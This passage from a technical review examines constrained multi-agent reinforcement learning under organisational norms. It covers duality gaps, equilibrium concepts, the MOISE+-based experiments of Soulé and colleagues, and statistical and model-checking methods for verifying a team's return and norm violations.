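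Chen and colleagues describe a joint policy by how often it leads to each combination of state and joint action. Total reward and total cost are linear in these frequencies. With one agent, the problem is a linear programme, solvable in polynomial time. With several independent agents, the probability of each joint action must also equal the product of the agents' separate probabilities. This adds quadratic equations, and they know of no polynomial-time method for the resulting problem. A team without constraints avoids this difficulty because it always has an optimal deterministic policy.

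In one example, two agents repeatedly choose between two options, such as two loading docks. They earn 1 at each step if they choose the same dock and 0 otherwise. Each step counts half as much as the one before, so the highest possible return is 2. The discounted number of meetings at each dock must also be at least 1/8.

Agents with a shared signal can meet at every step and use the less popular dock with probability 1/16, which earns the full reward of 2. Independent agents must each choose that dock with probability 1/4 to meet there with probability 1/16. They then miss each other 3/8 of the time and earn 2 × 5/8 = 5/4 on average. The multiplier bound is 2, which is 3/4 more than independent agents earn.

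This example depends on the agents reacting only to the current state, which never changes. If they could count steps, they could close the gap without a signal. They would meet at one dock on the fourth step, which counts for exactly 1/8, and at the other dock on all other steps. Agents in a Dec-POMDP remember their histories, so they can follow such a plan. Memory doesn't always help, however. The two robots can't use it because each of their episodes lasts only one step.

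Chen and colleagues then worked out how a gap of Δ affects training. They assumed that some joint policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition) and that the algorithm nearly solves the team's problem for each value of the multipliers. After T rounds, the expected return is below the best feasible return by at most an amount proportional to 1/√T. The expected violation, weighted by the highest multiplier values allowed, is at most a term that shrinks at the same rate plus a constant 2Δ. In the docks example, the algorithm alternates between sending both agents to one dock and sending both to the other. Each of these policies breaks a constraint, so no round produces a feasible policy.

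A strict norm does not satisfy Slater's condition, because no policy can have fewer than zero violations. The theorem therefore doesn't cover strict norms, even though they have no duality gap.

The agents could still use the alternating policies by playing the whole sequence in step with each other instead of saving one policy. Averaged over many episodes, they would then visit each dock often enough. *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Constrained Markov Games* (2025) takes this approach, using the successive solutions as a policy that changes over time. *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Locally Constrained Markov Games* extends it to agents that each have their own constraints and multipliers.

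Other researchers seem to have reached different conclusions about the gap. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023) proves strong duality for teams with partial observations, using a theorem that requires the set of policies to be convex, so that any mixture of two policies in the set is also in it. A designer can rely on this result if the team can use a shared signal to mix whole joint policies. The result cannot hold for robots that randomise independently, because the two-robot problem would be a counterexample. *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) accepts that cooperative problems can have a positive gap and describes it as a significant challenge for algorithms.

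### Training without a multiplier

Chen and colleagues also proposed a method that avoids the duality gap by not using a multiplier. In each round, the algorithm estimates how well the current policy meets each constraint. If it finds one that the policy misses by more than a set tolerance, it updates the policy to improve on that constraint. Otherwise, it updates the policy to increase the reward. Each agent adjusts its own probabilities.

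This method has an error of its own, which depends on how far the agents' individual contributions fail to add up. Chen and colleagues take the advantage of a joint action and subtract the sum of the agents' separate advantages, each calculated as if the other agents kept to their current policies. The largest such difference is ζ. For M agents and T rounds, the error in both the return and the constraints is at most of the order of:

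√( M / (T(1 − γ)⁵) ) + ζ/(1 − γ)²

Only the first term shrinks with more training. For the two robots' reward, the difference for a pair of aisles is 16(a₁ − p)(a₂ − q), where a₁ and a₂ are 1 for aisle A and 0 for B. It can be as large as 16, which is more than the highest reward of 10, so the designer learns nothing from the bound in this case.

The method can still work where the multiplier fails. In the docks example, Chen and colleagues proved that the method gets close to the best independent policy from a range of starting points. In their simulation, the policy met both constraints after about 2,500 rounds.

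In a modified version of the example, the agents earn a reward at only one dock and must meet at either dock at least 90% of the time. The multiplier method found the best policy in one round, but the other method never found a feasible one if the agents' initial probabilities of choosing the first dock added up to 1. This includes the natural starting point, where each agent is equally likely to choose either dock. A designer may therefore need to try both methods and several starting policies.

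### Convergence to a stationary point

Convergence theorems for constrained teams commonly show that the joint policy converges to a stationary point, where no small change to the policy improves the objective. Many of them guarantee neither compliance nor the best return.

*Distributed Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning under Coupled Policies* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies agents in a network, each with its own constraint. An agent's policy depends on the states and policy parameters of agents up to κₚ links away. Each agent estimates all the policies and multipliers, and improves these estimates by exchanging messages with its direct neighbours. It calculates its updates from rewards within κ + 2κₚ links, so it doesn't need information about the whole network.

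Dai and colleagues prove that, with high probability, at least one of the policies produced during training is nearly stationary for the multipliers at that point. The number of rounds needed to reach a precision of ε is proportional to 1/ε². Ignoring distant agents adds a further error. When κₚ = 1, the bound on the error in each agent's gradient contains the factor γ^(κ+1)/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.9, κ must be at least 43 to bring this factor below 1, although the actual error may be much smaller than the bound.

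The theorem applies only to the policy parameters. Dai and colleagues state that it doesn't imply that the policy satisfies the constraints, and they leave a bound on violations to future work. For example, if λ is 0, always taking A is stationary for the two robots because any change by either robot lowers the return. But this policy breaks the norm in every episode.

Stationarity doesn't ensure a high return either. At p = q = 3/8 and λ = 0, a small change in either robot's probability doesn't change the return to first order. The robots break the norm in about 14% of episodes, within the budget of 1/4, but earn only 3.75. They would miss a threshold of 5, which they could meet by both taking B.

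### Constrained equilibria

A constrained Nash equilibrium, also called a generalised Nash equilibrium, gives a stronger guarantee. It is a joint policy that satisfies the constraints and under which no agent can increase its own return by changing only its own policy while still satisfying them. The idea comes from game theory, where agents may have different rewards. A cooperative team is a special case of a Markov potential game, in which the change in a single function equals any agent's gain from changing only its own policy. For a team, that function is the shared return.

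*Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm that converges to a constrained Nash policy in finite-horizon problems small enough to list every state. The algorithm solves a constrained single-agent problem for each agent while the others keep their policies, then makes the change that improves the result most. The paper also bounds the number of samples required when the environment is unknown and guarantees that the agents explore safely while they learn.

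However, an equilibrium may earn much less than the best joint policy. If each robot tosses a coin to choose its aisle, they use the whole budget of 1/4 and earn 4. If robot 2 keeps tossing its coin while robot 1 enters A with probability p, the return is 3 + 2p. Robot 1 would gain by entering A more often, but this would exceed the budget. The same is true of robot 2, so the pair is in a constrained Nash equilibrium. They could earn 6 by switching to B together.

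The starting policy can determine which equilibrium the team reaches. If both robots initially enter A with probability 0.2, robot 1 does best by switching to B, which raises the return to 4.8. Robot 2 then switches to B, and the return rises to 6. If each robot instead starts by choosing with a coin toss, the return stays at 4.

The set of joint policies within the budget also isn't convex. The robots may choose p = 1 and q = 1/4, or p = 1/4 and q = 1, but the midpoint, p = q = 5/8, exceeds the budget because it breaks the norm in 39% of episodes. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* allows for such sets in one-step potential games, as long as each agent's constraints are concave in its own choices. Starting from a feasible policy, its algorithm finds an ε-approximate constrained Nash equilibrium in O(1/ε³) rounds. The algorithm requires exact gradients,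 which a team that learns from sampled episodes doesn't have.

Agents that share a signal can instead aim for a constrained correlated equilibrium. The signal recommends an action to each agent, and no agent can gain by deviating from its recommendations while still meeting the constraints. For example, the signal could send both robots to A with probability 1/4 and to B otherwise. If only one robot ignores its recommendation, the reward falls to zero, so this is an equilibrium. Its expected reward is 7.

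Correlated equilibria can also be easier to compute when the agents have different interests. In *Finding Correlated Equilibrium of Constrained Markov Game*, Chen, Ma and Zhou report that finding a constrained Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, so no polynomial-time method is known. They define a form of correlated equilibrium that is computable in polynomial time.

Ni, Maddux and Kamgarpour (2025), in *On characterization and existence of constrained correlated equilibria in Markov games*, clarify which departures from the signal an equilibrium has to rule out. Without constraints, these are only fixed replacements, such as "whenever the signal recommends B, take A", but constraints make random replacements matter too. Suppose a robot would gain by entering A but may do so in at most a quarter of episodes. Always entering is forbidden, but entering with probability 1/4 is allowed and profitable.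 Ni and colleagues prove that agents need not consider replacements that depend on earlier steps.

Ni and colleagues also study when such equilibria exist. A strong form of Slater's condition requires that each agent, whatever the current joint policy, can satisfy its constraints with room to spare by changing only its own behaviour. For vehicles, this would mean that each could avoid collisions regardless of what the others did. They show by example that an equilibrium may not exist without this condition when agents have separate constraints. If all agents share the same constraints, a much weaker condition is enough for an equilibrium to exist.

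Different roles in an organisation carry different norms, which suggests separate constraints for each role. A designer who trains the whole team can instead make every norm a constraint on all the agents and so use the weaker condition. The two robots meet even the strong condition at a budget of 1/4, because either can reduce violations to zero by taking B. Neither can reduce them below zero, so a strict norm fails the strong condition here as well.

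For one-step games, *Constrained Correlated Equilibria* (2023) gives the simpler condition that the allowed probability distributions over joint actions form a closed, bounded and convex set. The two robots with a shared signal meet this condition, since mixing two distributions that each stay within the budget gives another that does. Without the signal, the robots act independently and cannot produce every such mixture.

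### Guarantees by mechanism

None of these theorems directly guarantees a return of at least s. If a theorem shows that the final return is within e of V*, the team meets the threshold whenever V* ≥ s + e. The designer has to know or bound V* to check this condition. For the two robots under the strict norm, V* is 6, so a threshold of 5 allows an error of at most 1.

| Mechanism | Guarantee for the norm | Guarantee for the return | Main assumptions |
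|---|---|---|---|
| Full action mask or shield | kept in every history | none | correct monitor and model; robots can observe the trigger; a permitted action always remains |
| Fixed penalty above the gain per violation | kept by every best policy | equals V* at the optimum | training finds the best joint policy |
| Multiplier, one agent | average within budget, in the limit | approaches the best within budget | Slater's condition; accurate updates |
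| Multiplier, independent team | excess may remain, with a bound that includes 2Δ | approaches or exceeds the best within budget | full state visible; Slater's condition; near-exact solution for each multiplier value |
| Team training without a multiplier | average within a tolerance that includes ζ | within an error that includes ζ | full state visible; accurate estimates |
| Pairwise values on a coordination graph | none for the policy carried out | loose bound on the loss | the team's value nearly divides into pairs; agents exchange messages |
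| Distributed multipliers (Dai and colleagues) | none proved | nearly stationary only | bounded multipliers; enough exploration; connected network |
| Constrained potential game (Alatur and colleagues) | within the constraints, including during exploration | no agent can improve it alone | finite horizon; few enough states to list |
| Constrained correlated equilibrium (Ni and colleagues) | average within budget | no agent can improve it alone | shared signal; a Slater-type condition; proves existence, not learning |

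## Experiments with organisational specifications

No theorem guarantees a particular return under a set of norms, so a designer has to test how an organisation affects a team's reward. Chongjie Zhang, Sherief Abdallah and Victor Lesser made an early attempt in *Integrating Organizational Control into Multi-Agent Learning* (2009). They divided a network of learning agents into groups, each with a supervisor that collected summaries of the agents' situations and sent back rules and suggestions. A rule forbade certain actions in certain states, while a suggestion only made an action more or less likely. The teams learned faster and settled on stable behaviour more often. However, the supervisors were meant to speed up learning, so their rules were not requirements that a designer would check afterwards.

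### No, partial and full specifications

Soulé and colleagues' Assisted MAS Organization Engineering Approach (AOMEA) uses learning to help an engineer design a multi-agent system. The engineer builds a simulation, trains agents in it, studies what they have learned and then writes the final agents by hand. A program called PRAHOM connects the training to MOISE+. PRAHOM forbids each agent the actions that belong to other roles, and after training it infers an organisation from the agents' histories.

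The experiments tested the approach in four environments. In Pistonball, a row of pistons moves a ball from right to left. In predator-prey, a leader directs predators that chase faster prey. In the third environment, knights and archers fight zombies. In the fourth, taken from a cyber-defence competition, agents on a swarm of drones fight malicious software.

Soulé and colleagues compared how long teams of agents took to reach a threshold reward when trained with no organisational specification, a partial one or a full one. The partial specification gave the agents some constraints or hints, and the full one supplied hand-written joint policies as a reference.

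| Environment | Time with no specification ÷ time with a partial one | Time with a partial specification ÷ time with a full one | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pistonball | 4.7 | 1.3 | 0.90 |
| Predator-prey | 6.3 | 2.2 | 0.78 |
| Knights, archers and zombies | 4.0 | 1.1 | 0.71 |
| Drone swarm | 12.0 | 3.3 | 0.36 |

A partial specification cut training time by a factor of four to twelve, and the speedup was largest in the hardest environment. This fits the idea that rules shorten the search by removing options.

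The stability score is the team's average return divided by its best return, across versions of the environment with different settings. Soulé and colleagues conclude from the score of 0.36 that the drones had trouble finding strategies that worked in general. But the score depends on where the reward scale has its zero. A team with an average of 50 and a best result of 100 scores 0.5, and if the designer adds 100 to every return, the same team scores 0.75. In the drone environment, Soulé and colleagues' hand-written team averaged about −2,000. When all returns are negative, the average divided by the best is never below 1, so the score of 0.36 must come from a different scale or formula. It can't safely be compared with the other three scores.

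### Faster learning and a lower ceiling

The time ratios depend on the reward threshold, and Soulé and colleagues do not state its value. Suppose a constrained team reaches a return of 75 after 100 training iterations and levels off at 80, while an unconstrained team reaches 75 after 500 iterations and eventually reaches 100. The constrained team would reach a threshold of 75 five times as fast as the unconstrained team, but it would never reach a threshold of 90.

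Soulé and colleagues observed that partially constrained teams converged sooner than unconstrained ones, to a comparable reward. They remark, however, that unconstrained teams may end up better, because learning can fit a policy to the problem more finely than a designer's rules can. A designer who has plenty of computing time and needs a high return may therefore gain nothing from the faster convergence.

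If the ratios count training iterations, they leave out the time spent checking the rules within each one. In preliminary measurements from later experiments, Soulé and colleagues found that training time grew almost linearly with the number of constraints. If checking the rules doubled the length of an iteration, the advantage in Pistonball would fall from a factor of 4.7 to 2.35 when measured in hours of computing.

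### From trained drones to a decision tree

PRAHOM infers an organisation from the histories of five test episodes. The designer first supplies patterns for known roles. For example, an agent that observes "order received" and then takes the action "apply order" or "do nothing" is a follower. PRAHOM groups the remaining histories by similarity and looks for observations that agents in the same role have in common.

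In Pistonball, the histories of most pistons were close together, which suggests that they shared a single role. In the zombie game, knights tended to approach the zombies and archers tended to keep away. This difference is weak evidence for the method, because the game already gives knights and archers different abilities. In the predator-prey game, PRAHOM found authority links between the leader and the other predators.

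The drones had no clear roles, but PRAHOM found two patterns in their behaviour. They seemed to treat neighbours that sent messages often as suspect, and a drone within radio range of a suspect tended to switch off its communication and switch it on again later. Soulé and colleagues used these findings to write a simple decision tree. The team using it averaged about −2,000, close to the top five scores in the competition. They argue that hand-written agents can offer safety guarantees that trained agents cannot, because trained agents may behave unexpectedly. A reader can indeed follow a small decision tree line by line. Soulé and colleagues did not compare their tree with one written without the findings, so it is unclear how much the training contributed to the score.

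### The MOISE+MARL experiments

The paper on explainability and control has the most detailed results for teams under MOISE+. Its four environments are a predator-prey game, the cooking game Overcooked-AI, a warehouse and a cyber-defence simulation. Soulé and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They trained teams without an organisation in each environment, using four learning algorithms and five parallel instances of each combination.
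2. They picked the algorithm with the highest return in each environment as the baseline.
3. They trained new teams with that algorithm under roles and missions, with every role at a hardness of 1.
4. They compared the two kinds of team on seven measures.

Three of the algorithms, MADDPG, MAPPO and COMA, adjust policies directly. Q-Mix is value-based and combines the agents' action values into one value for the team.

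In the table, the first figure in each cell is for the team without an organisation and the second is for the team with one.

| Measure | Predator-prey (MADDPG) | Cooking (MAPPO) | Warehouse (Q-Mix) | Cyber-defence (COMA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 200.1 → 245.8 | 348.2 → 391.2 | 257.4 → 307.1 | 162.4 → 188.9 |
| Standard deviation | 21.5 → 15.2 | 15.6 → 10.4 | 18.9 → 13.8 | 17.3 → 11.2 |
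| Convergence | 0.65 → 0.85 | 0.75 → 0.92 | 0.74 → 0.88 | 0.70 → 0.86 |
| Violations | 12.3% → 0% | 7.1% → 0% | 7.8% → 0% | 12.2% → 0% |
| Consistency (organised team only) | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Robustness | 0.65 → 0.83 | 0.71 → 0.89 | 0.68 → 0.86 | 0.67 → 0.80 |
| Fit | 0.43 → 0.87 | 0.48 → 0.91 | 0.50 → 0.90 | 0.45 → 0.83 |

Convergence reflects how quickly a team's performance settles, and robustness reflects how well the team copes with a series of difficult scenarios. Consistency compares the agents' behaviour with the specification, so only teams that had a specification have this score. Higher is better on all of these scores.

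The organised teams did better on every measure in every environment. Soulé and colleagues used the algorithm that worked best without an organisation, so the choice of algorithm if anything favoured the baseline. The standard deviation of returns between episodes fell by 27% to 35%. This does not measure how much the five training instances differed, which a designer who plans to train only one team would need to know.

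The table does not support Soulé and colleagues' other conclusion, that Q-Mix produced less stable teams than the other algorithms. With an organisation, the standard deviation under Q-Mix was 4.5% of the return, compared with 6.2% for MADDPG and 5.9% for COMA. Only MAPPO was more stable, at 2.7%. Each algorithm also appears in a different environment, so the tasks alone could account for these differences.

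### What the zero violation rates measure

At a hardness of 1, even an untrained team would have a violation rate of zero, so the zeros in the table confirm only that the software applied the mask correctly.

Results at a lower hardness would show more about what the agents learned. Soulé and colleagues report that violations increased as hardness fell, but they give figures only for a hardness of 0. At that setting, the violation rate in both the warehouse and the cooking game exactly equals that of the team without an organisation. Even if a role with a hardness of 0 had no effect, the bonuses for goals should have changed the agents' behaviour a little. The two exact matches suggest that the paper reuses the baseline results for a hardness of 0.

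It is also unclear whether the violation rates are shares of actions or of episodes, a difference that would matter a lot to a designer. If 7.8% of actions broke a rule, and violations are independent, about 98% of episodes with 50 actions contain at least one violation. If 7.8% of episodes contained a violation, about 92% had none.

The specifications covered every observation, so the zeros hold only in situations that the designers foresaw. The robustness scores have the same limit, because the roles had a rule for everything that occurred, even in the difficult scenarios.

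### Why the organised teams earned more

The organised teams' returns were 12% to 23% higher than the baseline teams'. Adding norms cannot raise the best possible return, so either the baseline teams had not found their best policies, or the organised teams' returns include the bonuses for goals.

For a further comparison, Soulé and colleagues trained teams with roles but no goals in three of the environments. They called this version AGR+MARL, after the Agent/Group/Role model.

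| Environment | Return, no organisation | Return, roles only | Return, roles and goals | Share of the total gain that came with the goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey | 200.1 | 208.4 | 245.8 | 82% |
| Cooking | 348.2 | 348.9 | 391.2 | 98% |
| Warehouse | 257.4 | 278.6 | 307.1 | 57% |

In the cooking game, roles alone made almost no difference, and nearly all of the gain came with the goals. This could be because the returns included the goal bonuses, or because the bonuses taught the agents to finish dishes sooner, which would increase the task reward itself. Soulé and colleagues prefer the second explanation and take the comparison as evidence that intermediate goals help agents learn to reach the overall goal.

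In the warehouse, teams given only roles earned 21.2 more than the baseline, even though they received no bonuses for goals. Unless this difference was due to chance, the baseline team had not found its best policy.

It is unclear whether the reported returns include the bonuses. Soulé and colleagues define the return as how effectively the agents achieve the environment's goals, which sounds like the task reward alone. But their software changes the reward at every step before the learning algorithm receives it, so a total taken from the training records would include the bonuses. The size of the gains suggests that any bonuses included were small. If ε were 0.01, a single basic bonus of 5 for an obligatory goal would exceed the total return of any team in the table.

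A baseline might also fall short because its agents lack memory. Agents in the formal model react only to their latest observation, but the mask depends on the whole history, so it can give them information about the past. For example, a warehouse robot might see the same empty aisle on its way to the shelves and on its way back, but need to turn left in one case and right in the other. Without memory, it has to guess. If the mask permits only "left" after a delivery and only "right" after a pickup, the robot always turns the correct way. It then earns more reward than any robot with neither mask nor memory could, although a robot that remembered its history would not need the mask.

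The experimenters could settle most of this with two simple tests. They could rerun the saved organised teams and count only the task reward, and they could train teams with bonuses for goals but no roles, the one combination missing from the comparison.

These results are consistent with the earlier remark that unconstrained teams may end up better. PRAHOM works by forbidding actions, so its teams resemble those with roles only, which did only slightly better than the baseline in two of the three environments.

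### How TEMM infers roles and goals

The fit and consistency scores depend on a method called TEMM (Trajectory-based Evaluation in MOISE+MARL), which works out an organisation from how trained agents behave. It starts with roles. Soulé and colleagues define a role as a policy whose histories all share a common longest sequence. Take three robots with these histories:

| Robot | History |
|---|---|
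| 1 | lift, drive, put down, wait |
| 2 | wait, lift, drive, put down |
| 3 | choose order, check stock, update records |

Robots 1 and 2 share the sequence "lift, drive, put down", so they have the same role, which an analyst might call transporter. Robot 3 has a role of its own. With many histories, TEMM uses hierarchical clustering, which arranges them in a tree with similar histories on neighbouring branches. The resulting groups depend on the clustering settings.

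TEMM also looks for sub-roles by checking whether one role's sequence contains another's. As Soulé and colleagues word the definition, the role with the shorter sequence inherits from the one with the longer. This seems reversed, because a sub-role in MOISE+ has its parent's properties and adds to them.

TEMM finds goals by recording which joint observation followed which in the histories of successful teams. It merges these records into one graph and groups similar observations with K-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of K cluster centres. A goal is a set of joint observations that successful teams pass through. For example, if every successful warehouse team observes a load at the dock at some stage, "load at dock" is a likely goal. A mission is a set of goals that one or more agents achieve.

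The last step infers obligations and permissions. If agents in a role achieve only the goals of one mission during a certain period, TEMM reports an obligation. If they may also achieve other goals, it reports a permission. But behaviour alone cannot show whether an obligation was imposed. A transporter may deliver every load simply because deliveries earn reward, and TEMM would then report an obligation that nobody imposed.

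The results also depend on the analyst. Soulé and colleagues set the clustering parameters by hand, and they recommend that users study the inferred roles and goals and remove any that look like noise.

### What organisational fit measures

Organisational fit is the sum of structural fit and functional fit. Structural fit reflects how far each agent's sequence of actions and observations is from the sequence of its inferred role. Functional fit reflects how far the agents' joint observations are from the inferred goals.

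| Environment | Fit, no organisation | Fit, roles only | Fit, roles and goals | Rise from no organisation to roles and goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 102% |
| Cooking | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 90% |
| Warehouse | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 80% |
| Cyber-defence | 0.45 | – | 0.83 | 84% |

The paper understates two of these differences by reporting the difference between two scores as a percentage increase. It describes the change from 0.43 to 0.87 as an increase of 44%, but the increase is 102%. It also describes the fit of 0.91 in the cooking game as 33% higher than the 0.58 for teams with roles only, but it is 57% higher.

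Most of the rise in the score came when goals were added, as with the returns. This is partly because half of the score concerns goals, and teams given only roles had no bonuses to steer them towards any.

A high fit means that the agents behave regularly enough to be described in terms of roles and goals. It does not mean that they follow the designer's norms, because TEMM derives the roles from the same behaviour it scores. If every robot stood still, their histories would match perfectly and their structural fit would be high, though they would deliver nothing. A mask also makes histories more alike by removing alternatives, so it should raise the fit somewhat whatever the agents learn.

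The consistency score is more useful to a designer because it compares the inferred organisation with the specified one. It ranged from 0.76 to 0.89 and was lowest in the cyber-defence simulation, even though no organised team broke a rule. TEMM can therefore recover a team's organisation imperfectly even when the team complies fully. Soulé and colleagues also watched the agents in the environments they could display, such as predator-prey, and found that the agents behaved as their roles prescribed. This check does not depend on the clustering, but the paper gives no counts and mentions no independent judges.

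### Did any team meet both requirements?

None of these experiments reports how many teams both kept the norms and reached a stated reward threshold. The AOMEA experiments come close, because their time ratios can be computed only if every team reached some threshold reward during training. PRAHOM also restricted the partially constrained teams to authorised actions, so those teams were presumably complying when they reached it. But the experiments give neither the threshold's value nor a violation rate, so a designer cannot use the result.

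The MOISE+MARL results allow a rough check. Suppose the threshold for the warehouse is 280. The organised team averages 307.1 with no violations, so it seems to meet both requirements, while the baseline team fails both. However, if more than 27.1 of the organised team's average came from bonuses, its task reward would be below the threshold.

The average return can also meet the threshold when one of the teams does not. If four teams each earn 330 and a fifth earns 215.5, the average is 307.1, but the fifth team misses the threshold of 280. A designer who had trained only that team would have a compliant team that earns too little. Reporting the task return and violations of each training instance side by side would solve this problem without new experiments.

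### From simulation to deployment

Soulé and colleagues have since extended the approach into a method called MAMAD (MOISE+MARL Assisted MAS Design). In *Assisting Multi-Agent System Design with MOISE+ and MARL*, the designer models the environment, trains agents under organisational constraints, analyses their behaviour and transfers them to the real system. The abstract claims that the resulting systems performed as expected, met the design requirements and took less manual work to design, but it gives no figures.

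The software for the method is CybMASDE (Cyber Multi-Agent System Design Environment). Designers can write the simulated environment by hand or train a neural network to model it. After training, the software can send the agents' decisions to a real system over a network interface, compare the results with the simulation and start retraining when needed. The developers report validating the platform on a company network, a drone swarm, services on Kubernetes, a warehouse and Overcooked-AI.

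Kubernetes runs applications across a cluster of computers. Autoscaling adds copies of a service when demand rises and removes them when it falls. *Streamlining Resilient Kubernetes Autoscaling with Multi-Agent Systems* (Soulé, 2025) applies the same steps to this task, from training with roles and missions in a simulation to transferring the learned policies to a real cluster. Such a transfer puts a mask's guarantee at risk, because a model learned from a cluster's past records may not include failures that have never occurred there.

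Soulé's laboratory, LCIS, describes his doctoral thesis in the announcement *PhD Defence "On the Organisation of a Multi-Agent Cyberdefense System"* (2025). He applied the method to a drone swarm, a company's infrastructure and a set of microservices, small programs that together make up one application. The announcement reports better resilience, adaptability and autonomy than centralised approaches achieved. But the new systems are decentralised and also have an organisation, so either difference could explain the improvement. To find out what the norms contribute, an experimenter would have to train a second decentralised team in the same simulation without roles or missions, then deploy it and compare the two teams on the real system.

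## Checking and enforcing norms after training

After training, the designer has to measure the saved joint policy's task return and norm violations directly, because organisational fit doesn't show whether the policy meets the reward threshold and the norms.

### Testing the return

To test the policy, the designer freezes it, switches off exploration and runs K new episodes. The episodes must be new, since the designer may have saved this policy because it happened to do well in earlier ones.

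Let Ȳ be the average task return in the test. It differs from the true expected return V(π) by chance. Hoeffding's inequality limits the error if the episodes are independent and every return lies in a known range of width b:

P( Ȳ − V(π) ≥ t ) ≤ exp( −2Kt²/b² )

If returns lie between 0 and 10, the designer wants a margin t of 0.5, and the error probability may be at most 5%, then:

K = 10² × ln 20 / (2 × 0.5²) ≈ 600

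After 600 episodes, the designer can be 95% confident that V(π) is greater than Ȳ − 0.5. The average Ȳ must therefore be at least 5.5 to confirm that the policy meets a reward threshold of 5. The bound is one-sided because only a shortfall matters.

Reducing the margin from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the number of episodes needed to about 15,000. A wider range of returns also raises it. If returns can be anywhere from 0 to 500, a margin of 0.5 takes 1.5 million episodes.

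The two robots follow a schedule that sends them down aisle A in one episode out of four, so their episodes aren't independent. The designer can treat each block of four episodes as one run and test 600 blocks, or 2,400 episodes.

### Testing for violations

If a team breaks a norm in a fraction p of episodes, it completes K episodes without a violation with probability (1 − p)^K. For p = 0.1% and K = 3,000, this is about 5%. A designer who sees no violation in 3,000 episodes can therefore be 95% confident that the violation rate is below 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the rate after K episodes without a violation is 3/K. Hoeffding's inequality would need about 1.5 million episodes for a margin of 0.1%, because it doesn't take into account that the count was zero.

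A team with a true violation rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing this test by completing 3,000 episodes without a violation. The designer can instead allow one violation, which lengthens the test to about 4,740 episodes. The designer has to decide this before testing, because extending the test after each violation until the team passes would invalidate the result.

The designer also has to count how often the norm applied. If hazardous crates appear in one episode out of 100, a test of 3,000 episodes contains only about 30 in which the robots could have missed the reporting deadline. Even if the robots commit no violations in those 30, the violation rate when a hazardous crate is present could still be as high as 9.5%. No finite number of episodes can show that the rate is exactly zero, so the designer needs a proof to show that, such as the one for a full action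 mask.

### Testing both claims together

Two claims that each have 95% confidence may have less than 95% confidence together. The probability that at least one is wrong is never more than the sum of their error probabilities, so the designer can keep 95% confidence in both by dividing a 5% error probability between them. This works even if both claims use the same episodes, because the errors don't have to be independent.

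| Error allowed for the return | Error allowed for violations | Episodes for a violation rate below 0.1% | Margin on the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2.5% | 3,688 | 0.22 |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 3,015 | 0.34 |

The violation test needs far more episodes than the return test, so it should get most of the error allowance. This uneven split saves almost 700 episodes.

A designer who tests several teams and keeps one that passes also has to split the allowed error probability among them. With 20 candidates, each team's violation test gets one-twentieth of it, so a team needs about 6,000 episodes without a violation to pass.

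### When the results no longer apply

These results hold only for the policy, environment and partners in the test. In the version of the two-robot example where the team earns 8 with robot 1 in B and robot 2 in A, a team that always makes this choice passes any test. If a replacement for robot 1 always takes A, the pair breaks the norm in every episode, even though robot 2 behaves as before.

Small changes in the environment can add up too. Suppose the probabilities of the next state shift by at most 0.01 percentage points at each step, so the old and new environments produce the same next state at least 99.99% of the time. Over 500 steps, the violation rate can rise by up to 500 × 0.01 = 5 percentage points. If returns range from 0 to 10, the average return can fall by up to 0.5.

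### Calculating the answer from a model

Probabilistic model checking uses a model of the environment to compute how likely an event is, rather than estimating it from sampled episodes. The designer supplies the model, including all its transition probabilities.

*Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) describes how fixing the policy turns a decision process into a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities. A team's finished joint policy produces such a chain, provided each state includes the environment, the monitors and whatever the agents remember. A program can then compute both the expected return and the probability of violating a norm.

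The calculation is exact only for the model it uses. If the model assumes that the robot's wheels slip on 10% of moves, and the robot picks up a hazardous crate one cell from the reporting point, the calculation gives the same 1% risk as before. But if the real wheels slip on 20% of moves, the true risk is 4%.

The chain also has to be small enough to compute. Two robots on 100 cells, each with the five-state reporting monitor, have 250,000 combined states, and ten have about 10²⁷. Agents with neural memories are even harder to check because their memory is a list of continuous numbers, so the chain may have infinitely many states. Statistical model checking avoids listing the states by sampling runs, much like the tests above. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling (extended version)* (2025) applies it to several objectives at once.

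### Asking whether a suitable policy exists

A model checker can also search for a policy. Etessami and colleagues ask whether one policy can satisfy several properties, each with at least a given probability. In their small example, the first action reaches only goal 1, with probability 0.6, the second reaches only goal 2, with probability 0.8, and the third reaches each goal with probability 0.5. No single action reaches goal 1 with probability at least 0.3 and goal 2 with probability at least 0.6. A policy that chooses the third action 60% of the time and the second otherwise meets both requirements, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.62.

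The algorithm adds the state machines for the properties to the model and solves a linear programme over how often the controller takes each action in each state. It runs in time polynomial in the size of the model but, for temporal logic formulas, doubly exponential in the size of the query. The resulting policy may need both memory and randomness.

These queries concern probabilities, but a designer can express the expected return as a probability by ending each episode with an imaginary lottery. If returns lie between 0 and 10, the team wins with probability equal to its return divided by 10, so its overall chance of winning is V(π)/10. The state must then include the return so far. *Multi-objective Optimization of Long-run Average and Total Rewards* (2020) treats total rewards directly as objectives.

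For the two robots with s = 7 and a violation budget of 1/4, the joint query is whether the team can win the lottery with probability at least 0.7 and keep the norm with probability at least 0.75. The answer is yes, because a controller can send both robots to A a quarter of the time and to B otherwise. Robots that choose independently earn at most 6 within this budget. The algorithm assumes a single controller that sees the full state, so a "yes" may not apply to a decentralised team under partial observation, but a "no" does, because such a team cannot do better than a central controller.

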